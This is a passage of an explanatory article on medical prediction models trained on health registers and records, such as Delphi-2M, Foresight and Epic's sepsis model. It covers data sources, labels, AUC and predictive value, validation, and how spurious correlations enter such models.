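# Medical AI trained on national health records: accuracy, spurious correlations, confidence scores and unexplained surgical recommendations

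## National health records and the models trained on them

Many countries keep dated records of their residents' hospital admissions, cancer diagnoses, prescriptions and deaths. A national database links these records for all or most of the population, usually through a personal number that is the same in every register. Researchers train machine-learning models on these databases, and on large samples that resemble them, to estimate who will develop which disease and when. Some models also suggest a treatment, often without giving a reason that a doctor could check.

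In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old patient has a CT scan for suspected kidney stones, and the radiologist notices a cyst in the pancreas. The cyst causes no symptoms. Some pancreatic cysts turn into cancer, but many never do, and removing one means resecting part of the pancreas, which is major surgery with serious complications. The hospital runs the patient's history through a model that a research group trained on national hospital and cancer registers. The model outputs "resection recommended, 0.92" with no explanation.

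What that line is worth to the surgeon depends first of all on what went into it, so the records come before the model.

### What a national database holds

Denmark's national registers are a good example, as described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which used them. The Central Person Registry lists each resident's personal identification number, sex and date of birth. The National Patient Registry holds records of hospital admissions nationwide since 1977, and the Register of Causes of Death covers deaths since 1970. Because every entry carries the personal number, a researcher can trace one person's hospital diagnoses in order over four decades.

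Each entry consists of only a date and a code, nowadays from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The patient's cyst would be K86.2, "cyst of pancreas". Some researchers shorten the codes to keep their number manageable, and Shmatko and colleagues keep only the first three characters. K86 alone means "other diseases of pancreas", which also covers chronic pancreatitis, so a model trained on the shortened codes cannot distinguish a cyst found by chance on a scan from years of inflammation.

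National health records are created for purposes other than prediction. Hospital staff code admissions so that the hospital can report its activity and, in many countries, get paid for it. Insurers record drugs for reimbursement, and doctors certify deaths because the law requires it. Cancer registries come closest to having a research purpose, since they exist to count cancers. A diagnosis code therefore shows that someone had a reason to record a diagnosis, which is slightly different from showing that the patient had the disease.

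National health records omit diseases that no one has diagnosed, and registers of hospital admissions also omit conditions that a family doctor manages alone. The Danish data that Shmatko and colleagues used contain nothing on smoking, alcohol or body weight. Diagnoses from before 1995 use an earlier classification, which the team had to translate, and the data stop around 2019, when the reporting system changed. Scans, blood results and clinicians' notes mostly stay in the hospitals' own systems. For a pancreatic cyst, this last gap matters most, because a surgeon looks first at the size of the cyst, the width of the pancreatic duct and any solid part in the cyst wall, none of which a diagnosis code records.

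### From a record to an output: Delphi-2M

Shmatko and colleagues based Delphi-2M on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to predict which one is likely to come next. In Delphi-2M, the text is a medical history and most of the tokens are diagnoses.

The model receives a person's history as a list of codes. Each code appears once, paired with the person's age in days when it was first recorded. The vocabulary covers 1,256 diagnoses and death. The model also receives the person's sex and rough levels of body mass index, smoking and alcohol use, but doesn't predict them. A person may go twenty years without a recorded diagnosis while the risk of most diseases climbs. The researchers therefore scattered "no event" tokens through every history, one per five years on average,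 to give the model extra points at which to recompute the risks.

Delphi-2M turns each token into a list of 120 numbers. GPT-2 combines each token's list with a code for its position in the text. Delphi-2M uses a code for age instead, which makes sense because a heart attack at 45 differs from one at 80, even if each is the third entry in a person's record. Twelve layers then combine the lists. In each layer, a mechanism called "attention" sets how much each earlier token counts, and a mask hides anything that entered the record later or at the same time. The model has 2.2 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is far fewer than a chatbot has, but when the team tried a range of sizes, about 2 million parameters worked best for this amount of data.

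The last layer yields one number for each disease, and the exponential of that number is a rate, λ, in events per day. Two predictions follow from the rates. The chance that disease j comes next is its share of the total:

P(next is j) = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

The wait until the next event of any kind follows an exponential distribution whose rate is the sum in the denominator, so the average wait is one divided by that sum. Suppose that only two diseases were possible, with rates of 0.0009 and 0.0003 a day. The first has a 75% chance of arriving before the second, and the average wait for whichever comes first is 1/0.0012, or about 833 days. For the chance that one particular disease occurs within a year, the researchers use

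P(within a year) = 1 − exp(−λ × 365.25)

which comes to 28% for the first disease and 10% for the second. The arithmetic assumes that rates stay constant between one token and the next. Over a few years that is reasonable and over decades it is not, which is the other reason for the "no event" tokens.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the diagnoses people actually received next, and the time before each one, as likely as possible under the model. The trained model converts any health history into more than 1,000 event rates and recalculates them with each new entry. It can also simulate a person's future health by drawing the next event at random according to these rates, adding it to the history, and repeating the process. Shmatko and colleagues ran such simulations up to 20 years ahead, but warned that chance strongly affects any one person's course and that a prediction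 is consistent with a range of outcomes.

Delphi-2M has no tokens for surgical procedures, so it could not produce the recommendation on the surgeon's screen. At most it could supply a rate for pancreatic cancer, and someone would have to decide what rate justifies a resection.

Delphi-2M's data come from two quite different kinds of source, one of which is UK Biobank, a research cohort of about 500,000 people across the UK who volunteered between 2006 and 2010, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70. The team trained the model on data from 402,799 of them. The volunteers are on average more affluent and more educated than the general population, and a larger share of them are white British. Because everyone in the cohort had survived until recruitment, the data understate death rates at younger ages. Diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants' own reports,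 and this mixture left artefacts in the model's predictions.

The team tested Delphi-2M externally on Danish registers, using the records of all 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80 who lived in Denmark on 1 January 2016. They gave the model each person's history up to that day, without changing its parameters, then skipped a year and compared its predictions with the diagnoses people received in 2017. Delphi-2M was trained on volunteers' data and only tested on a national database, so descriptions of it as a model trained on a whole nation's records are wrong.

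### A claims model from Japan

The word "nationwide" also needs careful reading. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, used a database of hospital bills and linked clinical codes that a company, Medical Data Vision, collects from 519 hospitals. They drew 32 of those hospitals at random and kept about 2.3 million patients with at least two recorded codes between 2014 and 2024. The data therefore exclude anyone who never attended one of the 32. To make training more stable, the team also removed disease and drug codes that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, leaving 936 diagnosis codes and 994 drug codes. Removing rare codes is sensible for a model of common diseases, but it would be a poor start for a model of unusual pancreatic tumours.

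Aratake and colleagues trained their model differently from Delphi-2M, by hiding 15% of the tokens in each history and having the model fill them in. They then adapted it to make four yes-or-no forecasts for the coming year: whether the patient would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure or of chronic kidney disease, and whether a doctor would start the patient on amlodipine (a blood-pressure drug) or pregabalin (a drug used for nerve pain). They built the model in five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters. The disease forecasts benefited from versions with 32 million parameters or more, while the drug forecasts stopped improving at 11 million.

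### Foresight and its suspension

Foresight comes closest to being a model of an entire country. *New AI tool may offer insights into patients' future health* (Mathisen, 2024) describes an earlier version, which researchers at King's College London, University College London and their partner hospitals trained on the records of more than 811,000 patients from two London hospital trusts and one American hospital, including the free text of clinicians' notes. Its forecasts of a patient's next diagnosis were right 68% and 76% of the time in the two London datasets and 88% of the time in the American one. The developers proposed it as an aid to clinicians, for instance to avoid missed diagnoses.

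The national version covers far more people than the hospital version but has much less information about each of them. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, it uses de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, with over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. (A developer's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), put the number of events at about 8 billion.) Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) lists hospital admissions, vaccinations and emergency department visits among the sources. The team built this version on Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, according to the news site ZME Science. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers,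 called the data "broad but shallow" because they lack clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. The records also span only about five years, so those of a 64-year-old would begin in the patient's late fifties, whereas a Danish record could reach back to the patient's youth. Because the inputs are so different, the hospital version's accuracy figures do not apply to the national version.

Within weeks of the project's launch in May 2025, doctors questioned whether it had permission to use its data. The data included records from general practitioners (GPs, the family doctors of the NHS), who are legally responsible for those records and had understood that they were for research on COVID-19. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that anyone was training an AI model on them, according to Digital Health's *AI project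 to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). On 4 June the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, backed the committee's call for a halt and for NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Her main concern was whether the data had gone "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it would pause the project while its data protection officer conducted a review.

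In their defence, the developers had restricted the pilot to COVID-related research, gone through an approval process that involved members of the public, and kept both the data and the model inside a secure NHS computing environment. But critics questioned the approval itself. medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns on the privacy of health records, complained to the Information Commissioner in July that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it decided to process the data.

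Patients had little say over the use of their records. GP records were left out if patients had declined to share them, ZME Science reported, but that refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or registry entries, and no one can remove an individual's record from a trained model. De-identification also does not guarantee anonymity. Michael Chapman, who directs data access at NHS England, conceded that he could not be completely certain that nobody would be identifiable from such detailed records.

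Foresight still appears to be suspended. NHS England lists the project as "currently paused" on a page last edited in July 2025. In September 2025, the regulator, the ICO, answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England but withheld some of the information (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) does not mention a restart. The group writes that the project was paused before the team had requested the release of any output, that the team's 2026 preprint therefore contains no results, and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. medConfidential is a party to the dispute, and its reading is hostile. Still, the 57 million figure describes the size of the training data and is not evidence of how well the model predicts.

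### Labels, scores and the basic measures

A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, and it may differ from the patient's true condition. In *Towards modeling evolving longitudinal health trajectories with a transformer-based deep learning model* (2024), a study of registers that cover the entire Finnish population, the possible labels were 19 diagnoses, death and "none". A person with an undetected tumour and no new diagnosis in the records would be labelled "none".

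The Finnish study also shows how developers divide their data. From 7.17 million people, it excluded those who had died before the forecast period, had emigrated or had no healthcare records, leaving 5.17 million. The training set, used to fit the model's parameters, held 3.62 million of them. Another 517,160 formed a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The remaining 1.04 million formed the test set, which was kept separate until the end to measure the finished model's performance. The study used histories up to September 2015 to forecast the years 2016 to 2020. The gap between the two periods was meant to prevent tests already under way for a disease from revealing the diagnosis the model was supposed to predict.

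The model gives each patient a score, here between 0 and 1, and flags every patient whose score is above a threshold. Five invented patients with pancreatic cysts show how the measures work. The label is whether the cancer register records a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within three years.

| Patient | Score | Cancer in the register within three years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | no |
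| C | 0.4 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.1 | no |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. With a threshold of 0.7, the model flags only A, so it catches one of the two cancers (50% sensitivity) and flags none of the three healthy patients (100% specificity). If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.35, the model flags A, B and C. Sensitivity rises to 100%, but specificity falls to 67% because B is healthy. The same model makes different mistakes depending on the threshold people choose.

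The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five patients form six such pairs. A scores higher than B, D and E, and C scores higher than D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Delphi-2M's average AUC across diseases was about 0.76 among UK Biobank participants whom the team had kept out of training. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.83, although A's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

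### Diagnosis, forecast and recommendation

These measures apply to any yes-or-no label, but a good value means little unless one knows what kind of statement the label supports. A diagnosis is a statement about the present, such as that a cyst already contains cancer. A forecast is about the future, and with register data it is about a future register entry, such as that a patient will receive a cancer diagnosis within three years. A recommendation to operate is a claim that the patient will be better off with the operation than without it.

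A register shows how each patient fared with the treatment they had, but not how they would have fared with a different one. Patients who had a resection also differ from those who did not, often for reasons that no code captures, such as what the surgeon saw on the scan. Shmatko and colleagues therefore caution against reading Delphi-2M's associations as causes that someone could act on to change a patient's health. *From Prediction to Action* (2026), a paper on models of population health, argues that accuracy on historical data is no longer enough once a model supports intervention, because acting on its output changes what happens next and therefore the data the model would be checked against.

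The Japanese drug forecasts show how easily a prediction can be mistaken for a recommendation. A high score for amlodipine means that patients with similar histories usually went on to receive the drug. Aratake and colleagues suggest that such forecasts depend heavily on guidelines and prescribing habits. If a hospital printed "amlodipine recommended" beside the score, a forecast of what doctors do would look like advice on what they should do, even though the model had not changed.

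"Resection recommended, 0.92" has the same ambiguity. The 0.92 may be a score for cancer in the cyst today, or for a cancer diagnosis within some number of years, with "recommended" added by whoever set the threshold. Or the label may have been the operation itself. In that case, 0.92 reflects how often surgeons operated on patients with similar codes, and it would be just as high if most of those operations had been unnecessary. The surgeon cannot tell from the screen which of these the score means and has to ask the developers what the label was.

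## Checking a claim of accuracy

If the developers tell the surgeon that the label was pancreatic cancer and that the model is "90% accurate", their answer rules out the worst possibility, that the 0.92 only predicted what other surgeons would have done. But "90% accurate" is still too vague to act on. The developers also have to say which patients they tested the model on, which outcome they counted, how far ahead the model was predicting, what they compared it with, and where they ran the test.

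In its plain sense, accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. By that measure, a program that never flags anyone is 97% accurate in a clinic where 3% of patients have cancer. Journalists sometimes use the word for the AUC. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reported a model's AUCs of 0.62 and 0.53 as accuracies of 62% and 53%. Those percentages suggest a model that is right more often than not, but an AUC of 0.53 is barely better than tossing a coin.

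The developers in the invented case mean that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, which is more useful to know. That is a good result, but the surgeon can't tell from those figures alone how likely it is that this patient has cancer.

### Which patients

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the model flags. A surgeon seeing a flagged patient needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This value depends heavily on prevalence, or how common the disease is among the people tested.

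The developers measured their 90% on the records of patients whose cysts had been surgically removed, 30% of whom had cancer. The 64-year-old belongs with the patients at a clinic for cysts found by chance, where 3% have cancer. The calculation below uses 1,000 patients in each setting.

| | Surgical records | Clinic for incidental cysts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 300 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged (90%) | 270 | 27 |
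| Patients without cancer | 700 | 970 |
| Of these, flagged (10%) | 70 | 97 |
| All flagged patients | 340 | 124 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 22% |

As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The model makes errors at the same rate in both columns. The clinic simply has many more people without cancer for it to be wrong about, so false alarms swamp the true ones. A flag there raises the probability of cancer from 3% to 22%, which is real information and might well justify a closer look at the cyst. But if the surgeon operated on every flagged patient, nearly four in five resections would remove a cyst without cancer. (The 22% is an average over all flagged patients. A score of 0.92 may mark a higher risk than one just above the threshold, but how much higher depends on calibration.)

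Unflagged patients are less likely to have cancer when prevalence is low. In the clinic, 3 of the 876 unflagged patients (0.3%) have cancer, compared with 30 of 660 (4.5%) in the surgical records.

The effect becomes extreme with rarer diseases, and even a near-perfect specificity can mislead. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes EHR-FM, a model trained on the coded records of more than 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States, then adapted to predict 11 diseases a year ahead. At 99% specificity, the paper reports average sensitivities of over 40% in the American patients and over 70% in the Taiwanese patients across six cancers and five diseases of the heart and blood vessels. For cancers in the American patients, the sensitivity of the largest version of the model ranged from 21% for colorectal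 cancer to 43% for liver cancer. Pancreatic cancer was not among the 11 diseases.

If a disease affects 0.1% of 100,000 people, 100 of them have it. A model with 40% sensitivity flags 40 of those 100. At 99% specificity, it also flags 1% of the 99,900 people without the disease, which is 999 people. So 40 of its 1,039 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 4%. Raising the sensitivity to 70% only increases that to between 6% and 7%. If the disease affected 10% of the people tested, the original sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 82%.

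Four in 100 is almost forty times the rate in the whole population, so a health service might reasonably offer those 1,039 people a blood test, but it would not offer them an operation.

Sensitivity and specificity often differ between groups of patients, although the arithmetic above assumes they are constant. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. With the same threshold for every patient, the model had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99% among the youngest adults, compared with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 68% among patients over 69.

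That difference was large enough to reverse the effect of prevalence. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group (7.0% against 0.7%), so applying the model's overall sensitivity and specificity to both groups would give an expected positive predictive value of about 27% in the old and 3% in the young. The actual values were 14% and 23%, although the figures for the young are rough because there were only 54 cases. The cyst clinic's 22% is likewise only a best guess, because it relies on figures measured in other patients. Cancers in surgical records are ones that somebody already thought worth removing, and a model may recognise those more easily than a small cancer in a cyst that nobody was looking for. Only a test on the clinic's own kind of patient would show how accurate the model is there.

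### Which outcome, and how far ahead

A label can be wrong about when a disease began, as well as about whether the patient had it. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) used All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' health records to genetic tests and questionnaires. For each type of cancer, they trained a model on the diagnoses that doctors had recorded at least 12 months before the first cancer code. The inputs that contributed most to the breast cancer model included "carcinoma in situ of the breast", an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, and "acquired absence of breast".

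Those inputs still ranked near the top when the team moved the prediction back to three years before diagnosis. Many women who have lost a breast lost it because of cancer, so the model was probably, in part, picking up cancers that doctors had found long before but that were coded late in the database. Predicting such cases raises the AUC without helping patients. Park and colleagues treat the finding as a reason to verify diagnoses and their dates.

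Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Delphi-2M's average AUC of about 0.76 is for a person's next diagnosis, whenever it comes. Shmatko and colleagues point out that a next diagnosis often follows from an acute illness, or refines an earlier diagnosis, within weeks or months. When ten years separated the prediction from the diagnosis, the average fell to 0.70, a fairly small drop for such a long interval. The AUC for death as the next event was 0.97, but the last entries before a death often describe a person who is already gravely ill.

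In the case of the cyst, the surgeon should ask whether the developers left a gap between the last record the model used and the cancer diagnosis, as the Finnish register study did. Without that gap, the records may already have reflected another doctor's suspicion of cancer.

### Compared with what

Age and sex alone predict much disease, so a model should be judged by how much it improves on them. Shmatko and colleagues therefore calculated Delphi-2M's AUC among people of the same sex and similar age, which stops the model from scoring well just by giving older people higher risk scores than younger people.

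Delphi-2M also simulated one future for each of some 63,600 UK Biobank participants, based on their medical history up to the age of 60. In the first simulated year, 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% in simulations based on age and sex alone. After twenty years, Delphi-2M's figure had dropped below 14%, so by then medical history was adding very little to what age and sex alone could predict.

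Existing tests are a tougher standard. Delphi-2M did about as well as the risk scores that doctors already use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than those for death. For diabetes, although it works with more than a thousand possible diagnoses, it did worse than HbA1c, a single cheap blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The surgeon already has direct measurements of the cyst from the scan, and the developers' 90% figure doesn't show whether the model adds anything to them.

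The AUC can also hide the difference between a useful model and a useless one. Sun and colleagues tested a version of EHR-FM that received only age and sex, and its AUC for breast cancer in the American patients was 0.84. The AUC rose to only 0.92 for a model of the same size with the full history, but at 99% specificity that model found 33% of the cancers and the age-and-sex version found none. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, argues for this reason that clinics need to know the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold they would use.

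The AUC of 0.84 from age and sex alone is odd, because Sun and colleagues write that they matched patients without each disease to patients with it by age and sex. If the match had been close, age and sex could not have separated the two groups, and the AUC would have been near 0.5. The matching must have been loose, or it did not carry over to the test data, so some of the model's apparent skill at predicting breast cancer may come from identifying older women.

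For cancer, the most important comparison is between a model and the criteria doctors now use to decide whom to screen. Park and colleagues compared the two by lift, the rate of cancer in a selected group divided by the rate in everyone. To make the comparison fair, they had the model select the same share of people as each criterion did.

| Cancer | Existing criterion | Share selected | Lift, criterion | Lift, model |
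|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | Carrier of a high-risk gene variant | 1% | 4.71 | 15.3 |
| Pancreas | Family history of pancreatic cancer | 2% | 4.12 | 10.2 |
| Colorectal | Age 45 or over | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Stomach | Family history of stomach cancer | 1% | 6.64 | 4.43 |

For pancreatic cancer the model was clearly better, even allowing for the wide margin of error (the 95% confidence interval around 15.3 runs from 9.5 to 21.2). For colorectal cancer it was no better than age alone. For stomach cancer it did worse, though there were too few cases to be sure. The participants reported their own family histories, which people tend to under-report, and this may have made the model look a little better than it is. But the version in the table used only past diagnoses, and more elaborate models in the same study had higher AUCs.

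Lift can be converted into sensitivity, the share of all cases that the model identifies. If the 1% of people the model selects have 15.3 times the average rate of pancreatic cancer, then about 15% of all the cancers are in that 1%. The model's sensitivity at this setting is therefore about 15%, and it misses the other 85% of people who go on to develop the disease.

A lift of 15 would also be less useful to the surgeon than it seems. Pancreatic cysts and other pancreatic disorders ranked high among the inputs behind the pancreatic cancer predictions, so part of the model's success came from separating people with a known pancreatic problem from the general population. The 64-year-old already has a known pancreatic problem. The surgeon needs a model that can distinguish one patient with a cyst from another, and a comparison with the general population doesn't test that.

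### Tested where

Researchers can test a model on new people, at a new time, or in a new place, and these get progressively harder.

Internal validation tests the model on patients held back from the original data, like the test set in the Finnish study. A common variant is cross-validation, which Park and colleagues used. They divided the participants into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Internal validation can detect a model that has only memorised its training data, but it cannot show whether the model depends on local habits, because the test and training patients come from the same hospitals, with the same coding practices.

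Temporal validation tests the model on records from a later period, so it picks up changes in diagnosis and treatment. External validation, the most demanding kind, tests the finished model on records from a hospital, country or database that was not used to build it.

Delphi-2M has undergone all three tests. The 0.76 comes from the internal test. For the temporal test, Shmatko and colleagues took everyone in the cohort still alive in July 2020, skipped a year, and checked the model's predictions against diagnoses from the following twelve months. Most of these 471,057 people had also been in the training data, so this tested the model on a new period but not mainly on new people. The average AUC was 0.69. In the third test, in Denmark, it was 0.67.

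Only about 0.02 of the 0.09 drop between the first and last figures came from moving the model to Denmark. The Danish test skipped a year, as did the test that produced the 0.69 figure, so those two are the fair comparison. A drop of about 0.02 is encouraging, especially since the model had no lifestyle data in Denmark. But the results are averages over hundreds of diseases, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in both countries, so a surgeon interested in the pancreas should ask for the pancreatic figure.

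EHR-FM's 40% and 70% come from internal validation. Sun and colleagues divided the pooled patients at random, so the test patients came from the same Taiwanese and American databases as the training patients. The model found a much larger share of cases in one country than in the other at the same specificity, which is a warning that its performance may also differ elsewhere. The team also tested the model on 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients in California for six diagnoses, including pancreatic cancer, and it mostly outperformed a model that other researchers had trained on Stanford's own records. But they first adapted it with up to 128 local cases of each disease, so the result is for a model with some local training.

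Rigorous external validation is still rare. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, found 235 models in 84 studies, but few of the models had undergone it. The models that qualified for the analysis had a pooled AUC of 0.79, but results varied so much between studies that the reviewers warn against treating this figure as a general measure of performance.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

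A sepsis alarm is the best-documented example of what can happen after a model is deployed. It uses a hospital's live records rather than a national database, but hospitals adopted it widely before outsiders had tested it much.

Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic had built it with data from three healthcare organisations. Every 15 or 20 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals and early treatment saves lives, so detecting it a few hours sooner would be valuable.

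Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

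Epic disputed the findings, and the disagreement was largely about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about what the patient had and when it began. The Michigan team used a clinical definition. The same model can have two quite different AUCs, both correctly calculated, if two groups define sepsis differently.

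In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the alerts came early enough to give doctors new information. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations between 2018 and 2020. In 85% of those with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time excluding more of the late predictions.

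| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians had ordered any such test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Some of the drop may come from having less data, because the record contains far fewer orders at that stage. But the more likely explanation for most of it is that the model relies on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs probably encode this suspicion. A doctor who orders a blood culture is already worried about infection, so a model that reacts to the order is partly repeating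 the doctor's own judgment.

A spokesperson for Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. If those results are sound, they matter more than any AUC. They would show that an alert can help in some hospitals, perhaps because staff there respond to it differently, but they would not contradict the Michigan figures.

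Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived, across 227,091 encounters at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

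The new version was better than the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 in the same patients. At thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but its positive predictive value was 20%, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. The threshold needed for 60% sensitivity also varied, from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity.

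The alerts also seem to come earlier than before, relative to clinicians' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. Staff could see the alerts, so an alert may have prompted the orders that then confirmed it. The team found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this sort less likely. Second, the model needs a blood count to score a patient reliably in the first hour. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count,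 and in Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem of visible alerts by running the second version silently at three hospitals around Boston, without the local adjustment. They scored the same predictions in two ways. The usual method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for those who developed it and from the whole stay for those who did not. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. When they instead judged each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

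The usual method makes a model look more accurate because it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves the model little time to be wrong about them. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later alert that mattered. Their study is a preprint from a single hospital network, and the hour-by-hour figures depend on the chosen time window; the four-site study found 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour window and locally adjusted models. Still, the hour-by-hour method is closer to what a ward nurse experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time.

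How early a sepsis alert is depends on what it is timed against. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard research definition of sepsis. In the four-site study, the model's median lead over that definition was between 1.9 and 10.3 hours. An alert can therefore come before the patient meets the definition but after a clinician would have recommended antibiotics. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the second version's alerts save lives.

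## How strange correlations get into a model

Epic's first sepsis model probably relied in part on tests that doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Ordinary training produces this kind of dependence whenever an input correlates with the label in the records, whatever the reason, and decades of hospital records contain many such inputs.

Let Y stand for the label, here a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, and S for any single input, such as a code in the patient's record. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its average error on the records as small as possible. With the usual measures of error, a model does best when its score for a group of patients with identical inputs equals the share of that group who had the label. So S is useful in training whenever, in the records,

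P(Y | S, other inputs) ≠ P(Y | other inputs)

The condition means that, among patients whose records are otherwise alike, those with S had the label more often or less often than the rest. It doesn't depend on the reason for the difference. Both a solid lump in the cyst wall and the letterhead of a particular hospital would satisfy it.

In the registers behind the surgeon's model, a code for referral to a surgeon appears in the records of 80% of the cyst patients with cancer and 20% of those without. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is 4. It works on odds, the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not:

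odds of Y with S = likelihood ratio × odds of Y before S is known

A patient with a 3% risk has odds of 3 to 97. If the referral code is in the patient's record, the odds rise to 12 to 97, a risk of 11%. A model that used only this code would have an AUC of 0.80 on the registers. The code correlates with cancer because doctors refer patients whose scans worry them, so it partly reflects their judgement.

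After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model applies the frequencies in the old records to new patients. Its predictions will be wrong if P(Y | S) is different in the new hospital. One possible cause is a difference in prevalence, such as the tenfold difference between the surgical records and the clinic for incidental cysts. This is comparatively harmless, because S still separates patients with cancer from the others as well as it did before, and developers can correct the scores. But if the likelihood ratio has changed, S is stronger or weaker evidence of cancer than it was in the records, and correcting for prevalence does not fix the prediction.

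A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training records but does not reflect the disease and can fail elsewhere. In shortcut learning, a model relies on such a link instead of signs of the disease.

### Missing records and missing people

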